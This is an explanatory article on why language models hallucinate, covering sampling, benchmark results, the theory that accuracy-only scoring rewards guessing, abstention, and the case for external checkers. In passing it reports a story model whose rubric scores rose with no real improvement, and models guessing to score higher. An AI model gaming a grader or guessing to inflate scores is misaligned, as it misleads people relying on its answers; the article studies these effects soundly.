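# Hallucination in language models and the case for external checking

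## What hallucination is and what a checker does

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are each built around one. These models write fluently on almost any subject, but some of what they write is false. Researchers call a plausible statement from a language model a hallucination if it is false or if its given source does not support it. False statements are written as confidently as true ones, so readers cannot tell them apart by tone, and lawyers have filed briefs citing court cases that never took place. Developers therefore build tools that check a model's text before anyone relies on it. Many of these tools are also language models, and the main objection to them is that a program with the same kind of training may miss the same errors.

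### How a language model produces an answer

The model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. It does this using a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets their values.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers train the model on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. At each point in the text, they adjust the parameters to make the token that came next slightly more probable. Usually nobody labels the text as true or false. Facts and popular misconceptions both help the model predict the next token, because people write both down.

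The second stage, post-training, shapes the model's behaviour. After pretraining alone, a model might respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Developers give it sample answers to imitate, and they reward answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer, until it follows instructions reliably. Post-training can also make a model more or less willing to reply "I don't know", which researchers call abstention.

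Errors can enter at either stage, and also later. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, a survey of the field, sort the causes into data, training and inference, where inference means the running of the finished model to get an answer. What happens at inference is sampling. Suppose a user asks when a minor composer was born. The model might give 1874 a probability of 0.4 and 1878 a probability of 0.3, and spread the rest over other years. (Treat each year as one token, for simplicity.) The software draws one year at random with those weights, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text to get the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the ones before it:

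p(answer) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

If the draw gives 1878, the reader sees "born in 1878" but not the 0.3 probability. A second run may well give 1874. Developers can have the software always take the most probable token, which makes the answer nearly repeatable, though it may then be wrong every time. Many chatbots can also search the web and add the pages they find to the model's input. That shifts the probabilities, usually for the better, but the software still draws the answer token by token.

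### False, unsupported and hateful text

The simplest kind of hallucination is a false statement about the world. If a model writes that the Battle of Hastings took place in 1067, anyone with a history book can show this is wrong.

Other hallucinations are statements that are not supported by a source the model was supposed to follow. Suppose a doctor asks for a summary of a patient's notes, and the summary mentions a penicillin allergy that the notes do not contain. Even if the patient has the allergy, the statement is a hallucination, because the doctor will assume it came from the notes. A summary can also copy a mistake from the notes, in which case it agrees with its source but is false about the patient. A tool that compares summaries with documents will correctly pass that summary, because its job is to check whether the two agree.

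Biased and hateful text is a different problem from hallucination, though the literature does not always separate the two. Lamba and colleagues list biased training data among the causes of hallucination. Their example comes from work in which models, given Arabic prompts, produced ravioli, whiskey and the name Roseanne where something from the local culture would have fitted better. But a story in which somebody drinks whiskey makes no false claim, so there is nothing to look up. The same is true of most insults. Some bias shows only across many texts, as when a model writes a hundred job references and describes the women as "warm" and the men as "brilliant", though no single letter is objectionable. Some hateful text does contain a factual claim, such as an invented crime statistic, and a fact-checking tool can catch that part. For the rest, a tool needs a rule about what is acceptable,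 and people disagree about such rules far more than about facts such as the date of a battle.

### What a checker does and how to score it

The generator is the model whose text is being checked. A checker is any model, program or procedure that judges whether the text is acceptable; papers also call it a verifier, judge or detector. An external checker adds something the generator lacked when it wrote the text: another model, outside evidence, or a different procedure, such as running code to see whether it works. A user who only asks the generator "are you sure?" adds none of these.

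A checker can accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one. In a hypothetical example, a generator answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and a checker judges every answer.

| | Checker accepts | Checker flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 77 | 23 | 100 |

Passing a wrong answer is a false acceptance. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that the checker passes, here 5 of 20, or 25%. Flagging a right answer is a false rejection, and the false rejection rate is the share of right answers that the checker flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Of the 77 answers the checker accepts, 5 are wrong, or about 6.5%, compared with 20% without the checker. But somebody has to re-examine or throw away the 8 right answers that it flagged.

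Many checkers score how suspect an answer is and let the user choose the threshold above which it is flagged. A lower threshold catches more errors but also flags more good answers. To compare such checkers without fixing a threshold, researchers use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the checker scores a random wrong answer as more suspect than a random right one. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. A checker that scores the wrong answer higher in 1,440 of them has an AUROC of 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Even with a high AUROC, the user still has to choose a threshold, and the two error rates in practice depend on that choice.

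### How often current models state falsehoods

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests what models can recall and whether they recognise the gaps in their knowledge. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and abstaining is not penalised. The score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. Artificial Analysis (2025), the testing company behind the benchmark, reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0 at its launch in November 2025.

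A year later, the top score on the current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, is 67, even though this version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. The leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting, answers 79% of the questions correctly. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its description implies, the model gets about 12% wrong and answers the remaining 9% partially or not at all. Memorised test questions probably do not explain such results, because across 86 models, scores on the public questions and on those the company keeps private differed by 0.2 points on average.

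The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", and its definition needs care:

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

The rate excludes right answers and measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining on the remaining questions. For Claude Fable 5.2, the figures above imply a rate of roughly 12 ÷ 21, or 57%. Reading this as the share of all its answers that are false would overstate that share almost fivefold.

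Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate on the list, 4%. Voss (2026) misread this rate in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, writing that the model hallucinates 4.2% of the time. The rate covers only the questions that the model did not answer correctly. Voss also places the model among those that get at least 45% of the questions right, which leaves at most 55 questions in 100, and 4.2% of 55 is a little over 2. So the model states a falsehood on at most about 2 questions in 100, and it abstains or gives a partial answer on nearly all the others that it does not answer correctly. A low rate also doesn't show that a model knows much. A model that abstained on every question would score 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters according to its name, is third on Artificial Analysis's list at 8%.

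Recall tests use questions with settled answers, but people also ask chatbots about rules and figures that change. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun to test chatbots on such questions, and published the first report in a series, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, in autumn 2026. Its staff put the same questions to leading chatbots (five, according to Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds*) every day for ten weeks. They then annotated by hand the repeated responses to 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested matters such as voter ID and asylum support. They scored the responses on five criteria: factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and what the charity calls civic responsibility, which covers balance and not amplifying misinformation.

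Full Fact describes the result as mixed. Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots repeatedly presented outdated policies or figures as current, and several gave a rule that holds in one of the United Kingdom's four nations as if it held in all of them, which matters a lot to someone checking what they are entitled to. In a handful of cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Sampling alone could produce some of that variation, but the models or the pages they search may also have changed over the ten weeks.

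An earlier trial by the charity went worse. Chatbots made dozens of major errors when assessing false claims, according to Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust*. Full Fact (2026) found that the chatbots made these errors both before and after it had published articles on the claims, so a correction online was not enough to prevent them.

In January 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested 11 chatbots on 10 false claims from the news. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28% of the time (NewsGuard, *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). In May, a study by Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of the answers about elections (reported in Bloomberg Government, *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms*, 2026). But when NPR and NewsGuard built queries from Chinese,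 Iranian and Russian propaganda, the chatbots mostly debunked it and did better than search engines (Huo, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026).

These figures cannot be compared to find a trend, because their denominators and test conditions differ. Forum AI's 36% is a share of all answers about elections, while the AA-Omniscience rate leaves out every correct answer. A long answer also has more chances to contain "at least one" error than a short one. AA-Omniscience uses hard questions, NewsGuard starts from claims it already knows to be false, and tests such as HalluHard spread their questions over several turns of conversation. Only some tests allow web search.

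Even within a single study, the error rate depends on what counts as an error. DW reported that when public broadcasters graded four assistants on news questions, almost half of the answers had a significant issue of some kind, but 20% had major factual errors. Forum AI's failure rate on elections rises from 36% to 90% when bias and poor choice of sources also count. Voss compares the 4.2% for Gemini 4 Carbon with rates of 3.3% to 7% for other models on a summarisation test, which measures how often models make statements that a given document does not support. Those figures measure different things, though both are called hallucination. Comparisons between models on the same version of the same test are much safer.

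### The argument for a checker

The case for putting a checker behind a generator runs as follows.

1. Language models make errors that training does not remove.
2. Recognising an error is easier than avoiding it.
3. The checker's errors differ enough from the generator's.
4. So a checker removes many of the generator's errors.

The AA-Omniscience results only partly support the first premise. They show that the best models still make errors, but they also show a rise from barely above 0 to 67 in a year, which a sceptic could take as a sign that better training alone will eventually solve the problem.

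The second premise plainly holds for a sudoku, where checking a filled grid takes a minute and filling it may take an hour. It is much less obvious for the composer's birth year. A model whose parameters contain no information about the date has no more basis for judging "1878" than for writing it, unless it can look the date up.

Most of the dispute, however, is about premise 3. In the table, the checker passed 5 of the 20 wrong answers. If it had learned from much the same text as the generator and picked up the same misconceptions, it might instead pass 15 of the 20, while treating the right answers as before. The reader would then get 87 accepted answers, of which 15 would be wrong. That is 17%, against 20% with no checker, and the checker would still reject 8 right answers. It would do worse than before only because it shared the generator's misconceptions, and it might do very well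 on some other model's mistakes.

Critics expect that a checker will usually share the generator's blind spots, since developers train their models on overlapping text and by similar methods. Defenders answer that it need not. A checker can come from a different developer or use documents that the generator didn't have, and a program that runs code or recomputes a sum has not learned anyone's misconceptions.

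## Why training produces confident false statements

Whether a checker will share the generator's errors depends partly on where those errors come from. Three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech give the most developed account of their origin in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025). They revised it for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). They argue that pretraining produces false statements even if the training text contains none, and that post-training leaves many of them in place because most tests reward guessing more than abstaining. They prove the claim about pretraining and support the claim about post-training with an argument about incentives and one experiment.

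### The "is it valid" problem

The proof turns text generation into a sorting task. The set X contains all the plausible strings a model might write on some matter, divided into valid strings (V) and errors (E). A pretrained model gives each string x a probability, p̂(x), and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to the strings in E. Kalai and colleagues assume that the distribution of the training text, p, gives errors no probability. This assumption favors the model, since real web text is full of mistakes.

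In the sorting task, a program receives one string at a time and has to label it valid or invalid. Half of the strings come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. A language model can do this job without further training. It labels a string valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. The share of strings that it labels wrongly is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "is it valid". Theorem 1 links the two rates:

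err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid strings divided by the number of errors, so it is tiny when errors far outnumber valid strings. The last term, δ = |p̂(T) − p(T)|, measures miscalibration. T is the set of strings above the threshold, so δ is the difference between how often the model writes a string from T and how often the training text contains one.

The proof mostly consists of adding up probabilities. Suppose the model gives a false string a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|. That string appears in the sorting task with probability 1/(2|E|), so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the sorting error rate. Now suppose the model gives some valid strings a probability below the threshold. If δ is small, the model still generates below-threshold strings about as often as they appear in the training text. Valid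 strings can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, so the rest must go to false strings.

A single birthday makes this concrete. There are 365 possible dates, of which 364 are wrong, and "I don't know" counts as a valid answer too. Suppose the training distribution always gives the right date for this person. Here is what the formula yields for four models:

| What the model does | err_iiv | δ | Error rate the theorem guarantees | Actual error rate |
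|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right date | 0 | 0 | none | 0% |
| Spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates | 0.5 | 0 | at least 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always answers "I don't know" | 0.5 | 1 | none | 0% |
| Always gives the same wrong date | 0.501 | 1 | none | 100% |

A model with no information about a person could spread its probability evenly over the possible dates, always say "I don't know", or always name one wrong date. For each piece of text, the pretraining penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to it. When the training text gives the date for somebody new, the penalty is about 5.9 for the even spread and infinite for the other two, because both give the true date zero probability. Pretraining therefore favours the even spread, which teaches the model to guess.

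The bottom row is worth remembering as well. A model that is wrong with complete confidence escapes the theorem without escaping the error.

### Facts that appear only once

In an example from Kalai and colleagues, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They derive the second figure from the first using an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing.

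Suppose the training data contains 1,000 birthday statements, of which 800 are about 100 famous people, with eight statements each, and 200 are about people who appear only once, perhaps in an obituary. We can estimate the chance that the next birthday statement from the same source will be about somebody new by checking whether the person in each statement also appears in the other 999. In 200 of the 1,000 statements the person does not, so the estimate is 20%.

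The model can do no better than chance on the birthday of someone missing from the training data. The proof, in the supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, treats the missing people's birthdays as if they were drawn at random after training, because the training data contain nothing about them. A guess is then wrong 364 times out of 365, and 364/365 of 20% is 19.9%. These errors fall on the missing people. The people who appear once serve only to estimate how many are missing, and a model with a good enough memory could get all of their birthdays right.

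The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The singleton rate, sr, is the number of people who appear exactly once divided by N, the number of training examples. The smallest number of wrong answers to any question, min|E_c|, is 364 for birthdays. With ten billion examples, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 0.2 percentage points, which leaves 19.3% minus δ. With a million examples they subtract more than 12 points, and for the 1,000 statements above the formula guarantees nothing. The paper also describes a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is almost exactly sr, so nobody can raise this lower bound by much.

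Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not help. People write it when they lack an answer, regardless of whether the model has one. A calibrated model learns how often people abstain on a question, abstains at that rate, and guesses the rest of the time.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by varying the share of training facts that appear only once. They first trained bigram models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 facts about films each. The hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of facts appearing once rose from 0% to 100%. That is half the increase perfect calibration would imply, but miscalibration also rose, which the bound allows for. They then deliberately made a small language model, T5-Small, overconfident by repeating 5% of its training examples ten times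 late in training. Its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. In two GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination and only early repetition reduced it, by 8–10%.

These results support the direction of the effect in small models with film facts and synthetic biographies, but they cannot be used to estimate a commercial chatbot's hallucination rate. Kalai and Vempala, whose theorem the paper tests, reviewed it for the journal.

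### What the bounds assume

Calibration is the assumption that matters most. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. The theorem needs a much weaker condition, that the total probability the model gives to the strings above one threshold matches their total in the training distribution. Pretraining pushes towards this match. If a model gave those strings too much probability overall, scaling their probabilities down would reduce its penalty. The gap between the two totals, δ, equals the size of the penalty's slope under such scaling, so it is zero when the penalty is at a minimum.

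After post-training, δ can be large, in which case the bound may guarantee nothing. The preprint reproduces OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but much less so after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues therefore limit their claim of inevitable hallucination to base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained.

The bound is also useful only when plausible errors far outnumber truths. For a true-or-false question, |V|/|E| is 1 and Theorem 1 gives no useful bound, so the paper proves a separate version for multiple choice.

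The appears-once result also requires that the facts follow no pattern. *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025), a plain-language companion to the preprint, illustrates this with photographs of pets. A program can learn to label them "cat" or "dog", but it will fail to label them with the pets' birthdays, however advanced it is. Spelling and matching brackets follow patterns, which is why large models rarely get them wrong. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts a model has to have seen, such as the year *The Shining* appeared, from facts it can work out from a rule, such as that 2.345754 is less than 8.754.

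Some well-known hallucinations fit neither type. A published article tends to be listed in many places, such as journals, CVs and reference lists, so few articles should appear only once in the training data, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause may be the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. Their other example is counting letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The model receives the word in pieces such as "D" and "EEP", which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D.

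### Misconceptions copied from the data

Real training text also contains falsehoods, and models copy them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this under the heading "garbage in, garbage out" but leave it out of their formal analysis, noting only that it should raise error rates.

The classic test for copied falsehoods is TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2022. Its questions invite answers based on common myths and conspiracy theories. One asks which company makes the objectively best razor. Models often answered "Gillette", probably because of advertising slogans in their training data, according to *DISCO* (2025), a paper on steering models that uses the benchmark. The accepted answer is that no razor is objectively the best. As *CHORD* (2026) notes, the fluent and common answer may be the one the dataset is designed to expose. A model trained to continue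 text the way people do will tend to give that answer, and will do so more often the better it fits that text.

Post-training has since reduced such errors, but newer work on pretraining suggests that the tendency behind them does not simply fade as models train on more text. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied versions of two open models, OLMo3 and Apertus, saved during training. They gave each version some obvious claims labelled true or false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, then had it judge popular misconceptions and surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. A model that has learned to judge claims by whether they sound true will do badly on this test.

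The versions alternated between succeeding and failing, and further pretraining brought no steady improvement. In another test by Wen and colleagues, the prompt contains sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3, and the model has to work out the next sum instead of continuing the series. The larger OLMo3 model scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The researchers think that shallow and general ways of computing an answer compete for limited space in the model, and that the data it was most recently trained on may determine which one it uses. If so, a model can repeat a myth even when it has learned enough to reject it.

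### When the name is familiar and the fact is not

Post-training does teach models to decline some questions, and in 2025 researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, does this. They broke down its internal activity into features, which are patterns of activity that each go with a recognisable concept. One group of features pushes the model towards saying that it cannot answer. This group is active by default when a user asks something, and unfamiliar names strengthen it. Familiar names activate other features that suppress it.

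When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model answered that it had no record of such a person. For Michael Jordan, the features for a known person suppressed the refusal, and the model answered "basketball". When the researchers switched on those features for Batkin, the model named a sport seemingly at random.

The same mechanism can fail without interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write. The features for a known person were weakly active, and when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. These features apparently responded to Karpathy's name, though the question was about his papers. If other models work the same way, invented details should cluster around moderately famous people.

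The evidence comes from a handful of case studies on one model, and the account is incomplete. Switching on the unfamiliar-name features for Michael Jordan was not enough to make the model decline to answer, and many of the effects appeared only under very strong interventions.

### Guesses vary and misconceptions repeat

These causes produce different patterns of answers when someone asks the same question several times. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. A model that has no information spreads its probability over many answers, so its answer is likely to differ each time.

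A misconception has a different effect, because the training text leads the model to put most of the probability on one wrong answer. A model that has learned the razor slogan may well say "Gillette" every time. Researchers call this kind of repeated wrong answer a self-consistent error.

Methods such as semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies between samples, can therefore catch the invented birthday but will tend to miss the slogan. The two types overlap, though. An uninformed guess also repeats if the software always picks the most probable token, and a plausible association, like the one between Karpathy and a famous paper in his field, could make a guess fairly stable even with random sampling.

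### Scoring that rewards a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining, even a guess at someone's birthday with a 1 in 365 chance.

Suppose two models know the answers to the same 60 questions on a 100-question test. One guesses on the remaining 40 and gets 4 right, while the other abstains on all 40.

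| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Score if each error costs one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesser | 64 | 36 | 0 | 64% | 28 |
| Abstainer | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60% | 60 |

The guesser wins on accuracy and loses badly once errors cost a point. More generally, let an error cost L points and let q be the chance that a guess is right. The guess earns q − (1 − q)L on average, and this is above zero only when q is greater than

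t = L/(1 + L)

With no penalty, the threshold t is 0 and guessing always scores better on average than abstaining. A penalty of one point raises the threshold to 50%, three points to 75% and nine points to 90%. The guesser in the table is right 10% of the time, so a penalty of more than a ninth of a point would make abstaining the better choice.

Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost four times as many errors.

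The preprint reviews ten influential benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest that an unhelpful "I don't know" would get 3 or 4, while a fair answer that contains hallucinations would get 5 or 6. AA-Omniscience, by contrast, penalises errors.

The argument is weakest in its step from benchmarks to training. Kalai and colleagues state that developers optimise for benchmark scores when they choose data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, since model announcements often include tables of accuracy figures, but Kalai and colleagues do not measure how much of the remaining hallucination this optimisation explains.

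### Open rubrics and the four-model experiment

Some school examinations have long penalized wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. For example, a prompt might include the rule that a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses one, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% sure. If the penalty is not stated, a model that often abstains and one that usually guesses will each score best under some scoring rule. If it is stated, a single model can score best under every rule by abstaining more often as the penalty rises.

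GPT-5-mini could adjust to a stated scoring rule, at least by guessing more. When told in the prompt that only right answers count, it abstained 1.5% of the time instead of 63.2%, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. The older model had led on accuracy because it guessed more often.

A further experiment tested whether a developer who looks at scores would want to adopt a simple tool that reduces hallucination. The model answers a question twice, independently, and then judges whether its two answers are consistent. If it judges that they are, the user gets the first answer, and otherwise the model abstains. The experiment, run in February 2026, used SimpleQA and four leading models of the time. The published scores give accuracy and accuracy minus the error rate, so subtracting the second from the first gives the share of wrong answers. The last two columns are calculated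 from these rounded figures, so they are approximate.

| Model | Right answers, before → after | Wrong answers, before → after | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 32% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 32% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 32% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 67% | 8% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the four models. It also lowered accuracy for all four, so a developer who judges it by accuracy would reject it.

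For Claude Opus 4.5, two thirds of the wrong answers passed the check. A likely reason is that this model abstained on about a third of the questions even without the check, while the others abstained on 7% or fewer. It had probably already withheld many of its guesses, leaving errors that it would repeat. The judging step may also have accepted pairs of answers that did not agree. The published scores do not distinguish between these explanations.

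With an open rubric, which states the penalty for errors in the prompt, the tool improved every model's score at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9 points). Two details weaken this result a little. At a penalty of zero, the test used a different tool, which picks the better of the two answers and never abstains. At a penalty of one point, the consistency check already raised all four models' scores when the prompt did not mention the penalty, for example from 0.05 to 0.28 for GPT-5. Penalizing errors was therefore enough to make the tool look worthwhile. Stating the penalty in the prompt also made the models more careful without the tool, raising GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18.

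The models were still not careful enough. Without the tool, all four scored below zero with penalties of three and nine points, even though the prompt stated the stakes. They would have done better by abstaining on every question. The experiment did not include training on open rubrics, so it does not show whether such training would fix this overconfidence.

### Do models that abstain still need a checker?

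If a model can abstain whenever it is unsure, a checker may seem unnecessary. The researchers who proved the theorem think hallucination is avoidable. They note that a program with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers would never hallucinate if it output "I don't know" for everything else. OpenAI adds that a small model can sometimes recognize its limits more easily. A model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one that has learned some has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. In a short talk, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Vempala (2025) said that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero.

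Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises their definition of hallucination as any mismatch between the model and a computable function that gives the true answers. Under that definition, even "I don't know" counts as a hallucination whenever the function has an answer. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that a model must state falsehoods, and it does not conflict with the previous result.

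Even a perfectly calibrated model will give some wrong answers if it answers whenever it is more than 75% sure. Up to a quarter of its answers will be wrong if its confidence is always close to that threshold. Only requiring certainty would eliminate the errors, and the model would then answer almost nothing. Current models are also far from this ideal. Claude Fable 5.2 appears to get about 12% of the AA-Omniscience questions wrong, though it could have abstained on them without penalty.

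Misconceptions copied from training data are harder to remove this way, because a model abstains only when it is unsure. A model that gives a myth a 95% probability of being true will state it under any of the penalties above, since even the highest sets the threshold for answering at 90%. An instruction to abstain when unsure will not remove the myth, but better training data or a checker that consults a source might.

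In other cases the model has the relevant facts and fails to use them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with descriptions that fit two similar scientists, plus one fact that rules out one of them. In one example, the model must choose whether a physicist who did not formulate special relativity is Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. It may pick Einstein, because relativity and Einstein appear together so often in its training text that the "not" has little effect. Across 2,925 questions and eight set-ups with GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, the error rate ranged from 2.5% to 37% when the model saw only the two names as options. In many of the failures, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts on their own.

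The everyday questions work the same way. One example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, which would leave the car at home. The Gemini model got 18 of 500 such questions wrong, and the DeepSeek model got 182 wrong. Both tests forced a choice, so the models might have abstained on some of these questions if allowed. But "I don't know" would be a poor answer to the car wash question, because the prompt contains everything needed to answer it correctly.

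Web search does not fully solve the problem either. It can return an outdated page, which the model may then repeat with good reason to be confident. It does not help when a model miscounts letters or, in summarizing a patient's notes, adds an allergy the notes don't mention. Kalai and colleagues note that if the search finds nothing, right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess.

Abstention also discards correct guesses, and in research those can be the valuable ones. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences with given effects, then compared the proposals with results that postdate the models' training data. Models trained on more facts that appear only once made more discoveries. They also prove that if the new statements a model proposes have an average chance γ of being true, the model makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries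 for each hallucination. When γ is one tenth, that is one discovery for every nine hallucinations. A model that abstained whenever it was less than 50% sure would withhold all ten of those proposals, including the true one, but a chemist who could test them would want to see the whole list.

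## Whether recognising an error is easier than avoiding it

The second premise in the argument for a checker is that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it. If this holds for language models, a developer can catch some of a model's mistakes by asking the model whether its own answers are right. Researchers use the term "generation-verification gap" for the difference between how well a model recognises right answers and how well it produces them.

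Recognising an error may be easier than avoiding it, partly because judging takes fewer steps than writing. Suppose a surname consists of four tokens, and a model gives the right token a probability of 0.7 each time. It will write the whole name correctly about 24% of the time (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). When asked whether the name is right, it makes only one choice, between "true" and "false". A theorem by Kalai and colleagues also supports the expectation of a gap. It shows that a calibrated base model's error rate in writing is at least roughly twice its error rate in sorting valid statements from invalid ones.

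### Sums, stories and facts

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish computational, aesthetic and factual gaps, which have different causes.

The most familiar gap between checking an answer and finding it is computational. Anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 is 8,051, but finding those two factors from 8,051 takes trial and error, and the difference in effort grows quickly as the numbers get longer. Most computer scientists believe many problems have solutions that are quick to check but slow to find, though nobody has proved it. This open question is known as P versus NP. Checking a multiplication doesn't require a stored answer, so an ordinary program can do it.

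The aesthetic gap is the difference between how well a model judges stories and how well it writes them. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) measured it with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Each model wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared every pair, and picked the story that won most often. A much stronger model, GPT-5.2, then compared the pick with stories written in a single try. The picks won more than half the time even when the model chose between only two stories. They won more often when it had more stories to choose from, and the larger model gained more than the smaller one.

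The correct answer here is whatever GPT-5.2 prefers, which is a weakness. Human readers provide some independent support, since they preferred stories from a model trained on such comparisons to the original model's stories 70.5% of the time. But when Motwani and colleagues trained a model against a fixed list of criteria, its scores rose almost to the maximum while its stories showed no consistent improvement. To get steady progress, they had to compare stories in pairs and keep adding criteria. Apparently, a judge that chooses well among ordinary stories can still choose badly when the stories come from a model trained to score highly with it.

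The gap between recalling a fact and recognising it matters most for hallucination. People often fail to recall a name but recognise it on a list, and a model may fail to answer "What is the capital of France?" but accept "Paris" when somebody suggests it. A model can check a multiplication by redoing it, but to check a fact such as a composer's birth year, it has to remember the fact or look it up.

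Whether recognising an error is easier than avoiding it also depends on what the judge has to do. Picking the best of several answers requires only a ranking, but a checker that sees a single answer has to decide whether it is good enough. A model could perfectly rank five wrong birthdays by how close they are to the true date and still accept one of them as correct.

### Models judging their own answers

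In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed models their own answers and asked whether each was true or false. They took the probability a model gave to "True", known as P(True), as its confidence in the answer. For large models, this confidence matched accuracy fairly well, and the judgements improved when the prompt also listed other answers the model had sampled. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they could answer a question, but these predictions were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

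In the same year, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write critiques of summaries. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, and larger models wrote more helpful critiques. But the critiques apparently omitted some relevant information that the models had, so a model might rate a summary as poor without being able to name the flaw.

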